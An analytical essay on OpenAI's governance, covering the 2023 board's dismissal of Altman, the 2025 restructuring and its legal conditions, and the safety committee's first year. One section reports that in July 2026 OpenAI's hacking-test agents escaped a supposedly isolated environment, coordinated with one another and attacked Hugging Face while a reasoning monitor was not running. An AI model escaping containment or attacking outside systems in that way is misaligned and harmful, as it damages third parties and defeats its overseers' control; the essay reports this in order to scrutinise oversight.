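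A nonprofit board can't fulfill its duty to put humanity ahead of profit if it doesn't know what the company is doing, and it gets most of its information from the chief executive. This is why Toner could say the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety, as The Decoder reported in December 2023, while also complaining about what Altman had told the board on safety.

Control of the board was also at stake. Toner had co-written a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic, and she says Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her out. Willison (2023) quotes the writer Gwern's argument that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. He would have had three of the five votes if Sutskever had sided with him and Brockman. Altman later apologised for not handling a dispute with a former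 director "with more grace and care", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

### From dismissal to reinstatement

Sutskever told Altman of his dismissal in a video call at noon on Friday and called Brockman soon afterwards, according to Znews' *Cuộc họp 15 phút sa thải Sam Altman*. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It expected Brockman to stay on as president, but he resigned. The directors had told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they thought Altman would do everything he could to stop them. This left staff and investors unprepared, and Altman's supporters spoke up while the board stayed silent. By Saturday, Silicon Valley leaders were comparing the dismissal to Apple's firing of Steve Jobs, as Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Silicon Valley leaders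 are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*.

The remaining directors looked for a way to carry on without Altman and met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who confirmed the talks in court in 2026, was "not excited" about the idea, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The idea had some basis in OpenAI's own commitments, since it had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation. But the merged company would still have needed OpenAI's researchers to stay, and the talks ended without a merger.

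Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. It was also ready to hire other OpenAI employees. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that he had feared a mass departure. According to Courthouse News, he also wanted to stop the two men from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. His offer made it much easier for the staff to resign, because they could keep their colleagues and probably much of their work. The directors also depended on Microsoft for computing power. In testimony reported by GeekWire, Nadella said that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

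Employees threatened to leave en masse, as Hetzner (2024) recounts in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Their letter demanded Altman's reinstatement and the board's resignation. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after the crisis, says over 95% of employees supported those demands. Even Sutskever signed the letter. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that he testified he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

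Employees had reasons to sign other than confidence in Altman. Toner says employees heard that the company would end unless Altman returned immediately with a board of his choosing, and that some feared he would retaliate if he returned. Also, as in a bank run, an employee who expected everyone else to leave for Microsoft had little reason to stay, even if she thought the board was right.

Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, which would let employees sell their shares to investors, and Toner lists it among the reasons why people fell in line. The Financial Times' *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup* describes OpenAI as an $86 billion company at the time. An employee who owned one ten-thousandth of it had $8.6 million on paper, but needed a buyer to turn it into cash. Investors were unlikely to pay that price for a laboratory whose researchers were leaving.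 The three outside directors had no shares to sell, so they felt this pressure only through the staff.

An OpenAI lawyer told Toner that she would breach her fiduciary duty if she stayed on the board, according to Fortune (2023). She replied that even the company's collapse could be consistent with the mission, and she called the warning an intimidation tactic. Her answer was sound in principle, because a charity's directors have no duty to preserve a business that harms the charity's purpose. The lawyer would have had a better argument that this particular collapse would not serve the mission. The charity would have lost most of the value of its stake, and OpenAI's researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, whose directors answer to stockholders. Closing OpenAI might have ended the nonprofit's say over AGI while doing little to slow its development.

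On 21 November, the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers joined him. Under the bylaws, the old board had to agree to its own replacement. Altman didn't get everything he wanted, because he and Brockman returned without their board seats. Microsoft's say in choosing the new directors came up at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed Altman about conditions for his return that included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

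### Legal power and practical power

The directors had legal power, in that a court would probably have upheld their decision. They lacked the practical power to make it work, because that depended on people who were free to refuse. The board controlled the office of chief executive, the company's name and its models, but not where the researchers worked, who would invest next or whether Microsoft would keep giving OpenAI preferential access to its computers.

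A court could not have kept OpenAI's employees from leaving, because judges don't order people to keep working for an employer, and California law generally voids agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. The attorneys general who supervised the charity could have defended the board's right to dismiss Altman, but they had no way to persuade several hundred researchers to accept it. The capped-profit company's investors had accepted that the mission came first, but they had not promised to put in more money, so a court could not have required them to.

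### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 but not the report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Outsiders therefore know the findings only from the summary of a board that had already decided to keep Altman.

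According to the summary, the old board's announcement accurately described its decision and reasons. The board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had believed that dismissing him would ease management problems, and had not expected it to destabilise the company. WilmerHale criticised them for acting hastily, without giving important stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

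WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI treated this as support for keeping him, and he rejoined the board along with three new directors. The second finding is limited, because boards may dismiss a chief executive for much less than conduct that requires removal, and Toner and her colleagues had claimed only that they could no longer trust him.

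### What witnesses said under oath

The trial in the spring of 2026 added details missing from the summary. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. At the board's request, he had written a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman had at times deceived her and had told different people opposite things. Shivon Zilis, a former director who has four children with Musk, said that the board had expressed "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

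Molo told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to or misled them. Altman disagreed, The Mendocino Voice reported, saying he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about "the misunderstandings". The jury heard hours of evidence about the dismissal but decided the case on Musk's delay in suing, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). No court has therefore ruled on whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

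### Why the dismissal failed

In an Economist article described in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), Toner and McCauley blamed OpenAI's structure, arguing that its "experiment in self-governance" could not serve the public without regulation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* argued that someone who can destroy an organisation controls it if the director with the deciding vote won't let it be destroyed. Sutskever's change of mind closely fits this account. But the staff never had to carry out their threat to leave, so nobody knows how many would have done so, or how quickly Microsoft could have rebuilt the laboratory around them.

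Others think the board had enough power and wasted it. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and Nadella said he could not get clear answers from them and called the episode "amateur city". Toner's explanation for the secrecy applies to the days before the vote, but not to the board's silence afterwards, when Altman already knew and the board had Sutskever's 52 pages. The directors may have been protecting executives who had confided in them. Even so, they could have prepared better by lining up a successor the staff would follow, or by finding out what Microsoft would do.

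A fuller explanation might not have saved the directors. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed Altman's removal "for a long time". Murati had seen some of the conduct the board objected to firsthand, but she still wanted Altman to stay because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman, gave in for much the same reason. Since two of the best-informed people in the company backed down, publishing the evidence might have won the directors sympathy without persuading the researchers to stay.

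A third view is that Altman should never have lost his job. The journalist Kara Swisher thought the board was inept and had no good reason to dismiss him, which Marcus disputes in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*. Taylor responded to Toner's interview in 2024 by saying he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues". He cited WilmerHale's findings and the support of the staff, but didn't address her specific claims. The staff's support shows that dismissing Altman was dangerous for the company, but not that he had been honest with the board. The sworn testimony of four former colleagues is better evidence about his honesty, though some of them were also defending their own part in the dismissal. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* that if Altman did lie to directors to change who sat on the board, they had to dismiss him. That seems right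 for a nonprofit whose directors were the main check on the chief executive, although it doesn't settle whether they had to do it in a single afternoon.

In November 2026, the host of The Verge's podcast Decoder asked Toner whether she would dismiss Altman again. She answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She added that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and that she wants different structures in which more people take part. Altman had made a similar point to the jury in May about Musk's early attempts to control OpenAI, testifying that its founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person".

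## The 2025 restructuring of OpenAI and the conditions two states set

Altman's return left OpenAI's nonprofit in legal control of a company that needed much more money. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end that control. Its capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", according to the announcement as quoted in Not for Private Gain. The nonprofit would own some of the shares, with no more say over AGI than any other minority stockholder, and would pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

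Investors wanted the change. SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025 and could cut its investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). But two attorneys general were already examining the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review on 9 October 2024, after the first news of it. On 6 December, the office of California's Rob Bonta sent OpenAI a letter asking what its assets were worth and how it meant to transfer them out of the nonprofit. The office based its request on the article in OpenAI's certificate that dedicates its property "irrevocably" to charity, according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025).

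### The objections and the revised plan

On 9 April 2025, more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Bonta to block the restructuring. They were mainly worried about the charity's property, and wanted him to have it properly valued and transferred to charities independent of OpenAI.

In its open letter of the same month, Not for Private Gain was more concerned with control. It argued that control over how AGI is developed matters so much to OpenAI's charitable purpose that giving it up would pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity, the standard from *Oberly v. Kirby*. On this argument, a higher price for the nonprofit's stake would not have made the plan lawful.

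On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, saying its board had decided this after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition. They called it a misconception that the nonprofit would lose control, but they were right only because OpenAI had just changed the plan the petitioners had attacked. Their stronger argument was that nobody was diverting the charity's property, because the nonprofit's assets were mainly financial claims on the capped-profit company, which it would exchange for shares in the new one. They compared OpenAI to the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that controls the company behind the Firefox browser.

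OpenAI also argued that it could not carry out its mission without the change, because many potential investors had turned it down over its unusual structure and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a new one. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion, and OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI. This is a good reason to offer investors ordinary shares, but it does not determine how many the charity should get. The lawyers could not yet show that the exchange would be fair, because OpenAI had not settled the details.

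In its letter of 12 May, Not for Private Gain had already warned of a different weakness in the revised plan: the new directors would lack a primary duty to the mission. The old company's operating agreement put the mission first, but a PBC's directors only have to balance it against other interests, unless the certificate changes that. The nonprofit could therefore choose every director, and they could still lawfully put profit ahead of the mission. The two states later obtained a primary duty to the mission, but only for decisions about safety and security.

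### Who received what

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Delaware approved the certificate of OpenAI Group PBC that morning, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft has 27%, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors have about 47%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The restructuring removed the profit caps and gave all of these holders ordinary equity.

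The Foundation did much better than it would have under the first plan. In January 2025, the press reported a planned stake of about $30 billion, which Not for Private Gain puts at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two states to reject a later plan for a $100 billion stake.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to more shares if a condition is met. OpenAI's announcement promised "significant additional equity" if the share price rises "greater than tenfold after 15 years", but did not give the number of shares. The timing is also unclear. Not for Private Gain takes the condition to be a tenfold rise at any time within 15 years. If the price passed that level in 2032 and fell back before 2040, the Foundation would get the shares on this reading, but might get nothing if only the price at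 the end of the 15 years counts. A tenfold rise would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion.

Whether the charity gained or lost from the exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Under the old structure, investors could collect up to their caps and the nonprofit was entitled to the rest. The columnist Matt Levine estimated that the caps totaled about $272 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites this estimate but considers it too low. The table uses Levine's estimate and leaves out the nonprofit's own small capped stake, the warrant and any later dilution.

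| Total paid out by the company | Nonprofit's share with caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $0 | $65 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation is better off under the new deal only if OpenAI pays out less than about $368 billion over its lifetime. If the caps totaled $1 trillion, the break-even point would be about $1.35 trillion. Either way, the Foundation gave up most of its claim in the scenario the caps were meant for, where a company with AGI earns more than any company before it.

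Mowshowitz puts the loss at more than $250 billion and calls it potentially the largest theft in history. He argues that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares only to new investors. Instead, it also lifted the caps that existing investors had accepted years earlier. He doubts that investors who bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would have asked for a refund once the company was worth $500 billion.

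A commenter on his post replied that the whole of OpenAI would be worth less than the Foundation's 26% stake if it could never become a normal company. SoftBank's condition supports this, since it shows a large investor was prepared to hold back money. But the condition explains why new investors needed uncapped shares much better than it explains why the early ones got them too. Microsoft gave up some of its rights over OpenAI's business in the same negotiations, but OpenAI has not said what the other early investors gave in return.

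Mowshowitz also suspects that Microsoft insisted on a bigger share than the nonprofit's. OpenAI said that Microsoft had held 32.5% before the recent funding rounds. If that figure left out the nonprofit's claim, giving the nonprofit 26% should have reduced Microsoft's share to about 24%, but Microsoft ended up with 27%. OpenAI's announcement does not make clear whether the figure included the nonprofit's claim, so the numbers alone don't prove his point.

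Outsiders cannot check whether the exchange was fair. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent adviser, but her announcement contains no valuation. In the California memorandum, OpenAI itself represents that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and Bonta relied on that representation when he agreed not to object.

### The Class N shares

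The Foundation controls the PBC through a separate class of shares, Class N, not through its 26% stake. Fortune (2026) confused ownership with control when it reported that the nonprofit had ceded "74% control".

Two documents protect the Class N rights: the California memorandum, which has 28 numbered paragraphs, and Delaware's Statement of No Objection, issued a day later. Their conditions largely match, and the clause on safety decisions is almost identical in both. Not for Private Gain counts 20 concessions and pairs most of the California paragraphs with one from Delaware's statement.

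Paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors. It also gives the board the power to remove them, but without the word "sole". Jennings's announcement makes the same distinction. Transformer and Mowshowitz both overlooked this distinction and described the two powers as the Foundation's alone.

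According to Not for Private Gain, Article V of the PBC's certificate also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI had promised in its May letter that the nonprofit could remove directors "at any time, for any reason". The Foundation has that power, but OpenAI had not promised that it would be exclusive.

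With 26% of the votes, the Foundation cannot block a director's removal by itself, since that takes more than a third. But assuming one vote per share, its opponents would need about 90% of all the other votes to reach the required two-thirds, and they could not do so without Microsoft. If they did remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so the stockholders could not install a board of their own. They could still make it risky for a director to put the mission ahead of their returns.

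The Foundation could weaken its position by selling shares to pay for grants. If its stake fell to 10%, its opponents would need only 74% of the other votes. The Foundation would still have its Class N shares and could appoint every director, but those shares would be harder to protect.

Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell its material assets, or go through a merger or similar deal that counts as a liquidation. It also needs approval to issue more Class N shares or to amend its certificate in a way that singles out Class N for worse treatment.

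The same paragraph requires approval for new shares that carry a vote on the election of directors, except for some issues of Class B shares, including those used to pay for acquisitions. The exception suggests that Class B shares can carry such a vote, since it would otherwise be unnecessary, though Mowshowitz reads the provision as a ban on votes for Class B. Class B shares may also count in the two-thirds vote on removing directors. If so, OpenAI could dilute the Foundation's share of that vote by using Class B stock to buy other companies.

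The list does not include the choice of chief executive, annual budgets, ordinary licences or most contracts with customers. In 2023, four directors of the nonprofit could dismiss Altman in an afternoon. To dismiss him now, the Foundation's board would have to persuade the PBC's directors to do it, or replace them with people who would.

Under paragraph 2, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up its Class N shares. The Foundation keeps its control of the PBC and its approval rights only while it holds those shares. The directors could not lawfully surrender them as a favour to investors, because they owe their loyalty to the mission, and an attorney general could sue them if they did. But the memorandum does not expressly require them to warn Bonta first. They must give notice of a "change of control", which the memorandum does not define, and of amendments to the certificate that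 reduce the Class N rights. Bonta would have a good argument that a surrender is a change of control, but he might only be able to make it after the Foundation had given up the shares.

### Decisions about safety and security

Paragraph 8 contains the most important departure from ordinary PBC law. It requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' returns or anything else. The rule is in the PBC's certificate, under a section of Delaware law that lets a certificate alter how a board exercises its powers. In the earlier hypothetical release, where directors knowingly chose $10 billion over the mission, the rule would probably make an otherwise lawful decision a breach.

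Neither state published a definition of "safety and security". The rule covers everything the Safety and Security Committee does, but it is uncertain how much more it covers. A decision to shorten a model's safety tests is clearly a safety issue. The PBC's directors could call the amount of computing power they give safety researchers an ordinary business decision, even though it determines how much safety research gets done. The rule also might not cover lobbying against a law that would require outside testing, and *Not for Private Gain* criticizes it for not explicitly extending to lobbying. The Midas Project, a watchdog group whose analysis thezvi quotes, expects OpenAI to treat pricing, partnerships, release dates and the allocation of computing power as outside the rule too.

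On issues other than safety and security, the directors balance the mission against profit. OpenAI therefore has a reason to classify few issues as safety and security, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking it to publish how it decides which ones qualify.

A director who considers only the mission can still make the choice that commercial interests would favour. The Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out. A director could therefore vote for an early release because OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and sincerely believe that this serves the mission. The rule stops directors from openly weighing stockholders' returns against safety, but it does much less to counter the belief that what is good for OpenAI is good for humanity.

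The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is meant to be the stronger check. Paragraph 9 keeps it in the nonprofit and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It can therefore overrule the PBC's managers without proving that they broke a rule.

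Most of the detail is in documents that the public has not seen. The committee's powers come from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, and its approval right must be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. OpenAI had to give Bonta the contract but did not have to publish it. Paragraph 11, which covers release, does not mention halting a training run or an internal test, although OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing in July 2026. The approval right in paragraph 9 could cover such decisions, depending on the contract.

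Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the Foundation's board and stay off the PBC's, but the memorandum does not bar the committee's other members from the PBC's board. The first chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any further information they get on safety. This access addresses the 2023 board's complaint that it depended on Altman for information, although the PBC's board may itself know little about what happens in the company's tests.

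### Resources, notice and enforcement

A committee of part-time directors needs staff to question a company with thousands of employees. Paragraph 13 obliges the PBC to give the Foundation the people, research, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and the PBC cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. The main limit is that access to advanced research must preserve the value of the intellectual property. This is one of the strongest terms in the memorandum, provided that the Foundation's directors request the resources.

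Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut to the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The period does not begin until he has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But he cannot veto these changes. To stop one, he would have to persuade a judge within about three weeks, whereas Jennings took more than a year to review the restructuring itself.

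Another gap in the duty to give notice is that it does not cover repeal of the safety rule. Not for Private Gain places that rule in Article III of the PBC's certificate, next to the mission, so the PBC could not repeal it without the Foundation's approval. Bonta is entitled to notice of "any change to the PBC mission", but repealing the safety rule would leave the mission as it is and only let the directors weigh profit against the mission. A lawyer for the state could answer that OpenAI agreed to the rule in paragraph 8 and would break the memorandum by dropping it. That is reasonable, but paragraph 8 only describes what the certificate "contains", and OpenAI could argue that this meant the certificate as it stood on the day it was filed.

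It is also unclear whom the memorandum binds. Many of its paragraphs are about what the PBC will do, such as publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. But the parties are the Foundation and the Attorney General, and it is dated the day before the PBC was created. If the PBC failed to publish its report, Bonta's safest course would be to sue the Foundation for not using its control to make the PBC comply.

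Under paragraph 24, he would bring that case in the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no fines. Because it is an agreement, not a court order, OpenAI would not be in contempt merely for breaking it. A judge would first have to find a breach, and could then order the Foundation to comply.

The memorandum has no end date, and under paragraph 27 it ends only if both sides agree in writing. But a later attorney general could release OpenAI from it without the approval of a court or anyone else.

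Bonta gave up little in return. Under paragraph 22, his promise not to object holds only if OpenAI told him every material fact. Paragraph 23 leaves other litigation unaffected, and in paragraph 28 he "reserves all rights and waives none". California was therefore free to sue the Foundation and the PBC in November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes. The agreement did not stop private plaintiffs either. The day after the restructuring, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

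### Whether the nonprofit kept control

The two states and OpenAI presented the outcome as a success for the charity. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said the concessions ensured that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the Foundation as still in control and claims "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

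The case for the 2025 restructuring is strong when compared with the December 2024 plan. That plan would have left the nonprofit with a smaller stake, no right to choose directors and no power over model releases. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their influence, because they supervise charities and not public benefit corporations (PBCs). Now they can act against the Foundation's directors if they tolerate a PBC board that ignores the mission, or if the committee allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

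The nonprofit lost a good deal of power in the restructuring. It used to manage the whole company, and the mission came first in every decision. It was also supposed to govern AGI, which Microsoft's licence excluded. The Foundation now has no special rights over AGI beyond its safety powers and its right to choose directors, and Microsoft's licence extends to models built after AGI. Not for Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss", though it considers the final deal a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

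But the old powers were less useful than they looked. In 2023 the board had full legal control but could not prevent the return of the chief executive it had dismissed. Even Mowshowitz, who condemns the financial terms, is "reasonably happy" with the terms on control and accepts that the previous arrangement could not have lasted, though he would have preferred the Foundation to have direct power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive.

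The more serious objection is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. When the restructuring was completed, every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of the PBC. With that much overlap, the Foundation's directors would mostly be replacing themselves if they used their right to replace the PBC's board. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

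Not for Private Gain suggests that this right could also help defend against a hostile takeover. In February 2025, soon after Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights for this purpose. Class N shares would serve it well. If the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the shares protect the company's existing leadership from Musk, Microsoft and other large investors, and do little for the public.

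The states tried to separate the boards a little. Directors who sit on both must take annual training in their duties to each. Within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation also had to have a director besides Kolter who was not on the PBC's board. California's paragraph 14 specifies a "current" Foundation director for that position, which suggests that someone already on the Foundation's board should leave the PBC's. Jennings's announcement requires only that at least two directors sit on the Foundation's board alone, so OpenAI could comply by appointing someone new. Under either version, the directors who sit on both boards can still outvote those two.

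The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company it is supposed to restrain. Not for Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for growth at times when the public needs caution. This problem was arguably worse under the old structure, because the nonprofit's claim to the surplus was worth nothing unless OpenAI became enormously profitable. Now the Foundation at least has $130 billion in shares to lose if a reckless release ruins the company.

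The shares also give the Foundation money it can use now. In September 2025, before the restructuring, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits. The Foundation then committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which covers technical safety, cybersecurity and the economic effects of AI, but gave no timetable. By September 2026, Not for Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. In November, investors valued the whole company at $1.25 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, so the stake is probably worth considerably more now.

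That money could do a great deal of good, but it does not replace control. The Foundation could cure a disease and still fail in its legal purpose if it let the PBC release an AGI that harmed people. The safety committee's veto bears more directly on that purpose. It may also be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the board tried to use in 2023, because the committee can stop a model's release without removing someone the staff want to keep.

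## OpenAI's first year under the conditions, and California's lawsuit

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has already used its power to delay models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified on 12 May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not for Private Gain quotes the testimony in its September 2026 update and calls it encouraging.

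Kolter's sworn testimony suggests that the committee can restrain the company without a revolt like the one that defeated the board in 2023. A request for more test results doesn't threaten anyone's job or share sale, so employees have little reason to fight it. But OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee asked for the two delays. The requests may predate the restructuring, because the committee has had its powers since September 2024. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, because managers may respect the committee or it may never have asked them to give up much.

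### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its newest models could hack. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Hundreds of agents got out and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until days later, after Hugging Face had raised the alarm.

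OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before that. Not for Private Gain gives a chronology, based partly on the company's own reports, that begins on 12 May, the day Kolter testified. By then, agents that were meant to work separately were exchanging messages. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and by 7 July OpenAI had patched it and resumed testing. The software that checks the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble did not run on these tests.

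The decisions to continue in June and to resume in July were plainly about safety and security. On such matters, the 2025 terms give the committee an approval right and require the PBC's directors to consider only the mission. Engineers probably made both decisions and may not have told the board, so it is possible that no director broke that rule. Delaware law rarely holds directors responsible for problems they did not know about. To hold them responsible, a plaintiff must show that the directors made no serious attempt to set up a system for reporting such problems, or knowingly ignored its warnings.

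Not for Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. Kolter receives whatever the PBC's directors regularly receive, but he would not have learned of the escapes that way if the directors were never told. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. The company also paused some training and testing when its next flagship model, Astra, approached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. In September the coalition was still asking what, if anything, the committee had done in response.

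By late June at the latest, the nonprofit therefore had cause to step in, and there is no public evidence that it did so before the attack. If OpenAI's staff kept information from the committee, the committee needs better access and its own staff. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, the directors' judgment would be at fault, and more staff would not fix that.

### The disputed conditions

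Not for Private Gain rated OpenAI on all 20 concessions in its September update and found no outright breach. It rated the company compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight more, where it had seen no public sign of a breach. It rated three as "potentially noncompliant": the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, the supply of staff and resources to the nonprofit, and the requirement that most of the PBC's directors be independent.

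These judgments come from OpenAI's opponents. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who signed the update, is also counsel in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by private groups against OpenAI and four rivals. The opponents' reluctance to allege a clear breach counts in OpenAI's favour, but less so where the evidence is secret, as it is for the committee's contract.

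**Overlapping boards.** In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board only. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published on the first anniversary of the deal, lists 11 Foundation directors, all of whom except Christiano and Kolter are also on the PBC's board. It acknowledges that OpenAI met the minimum requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but suggests that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident.

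Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's condition, which a newcomer can meet. It may not satisfy California's, which calls for a "current" Foundation director. Christiano qualifies if "current" means in office at the deadline, but not if it means already a director when the parties signed in October 2025.

The choice between these readings makes little practical difference. If an existing director had given up a PBC seat instead, eight of the Foundation's ten directors would still have served on both boards. With Christiano, nine of 11 do. Assuming a simple majority is enough, replacing the PBC's board takes six votes in either case. Kolter and one ally would have to persuade four colleagues to vote to replace a board they sit on. Christiano's expertise probably matters more than his vote, since he can question OpenAI's researchers about their tests in a way that a banker cannot.

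**Staff for oversight.** Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the PBC, although it has hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive in September. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor replied that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

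His answer reasonably describes who runs the safety tests, but not a charity whose committee can halt a model's release. The Foundation's board makes the final decision on how much free help it can reasonably take from the PBC, so the most likely reason the committee has no staff is that the directors have not asked for any. However, the agreement that governs this support is not public, so OpenAI may have lent the committee people without announcing it.

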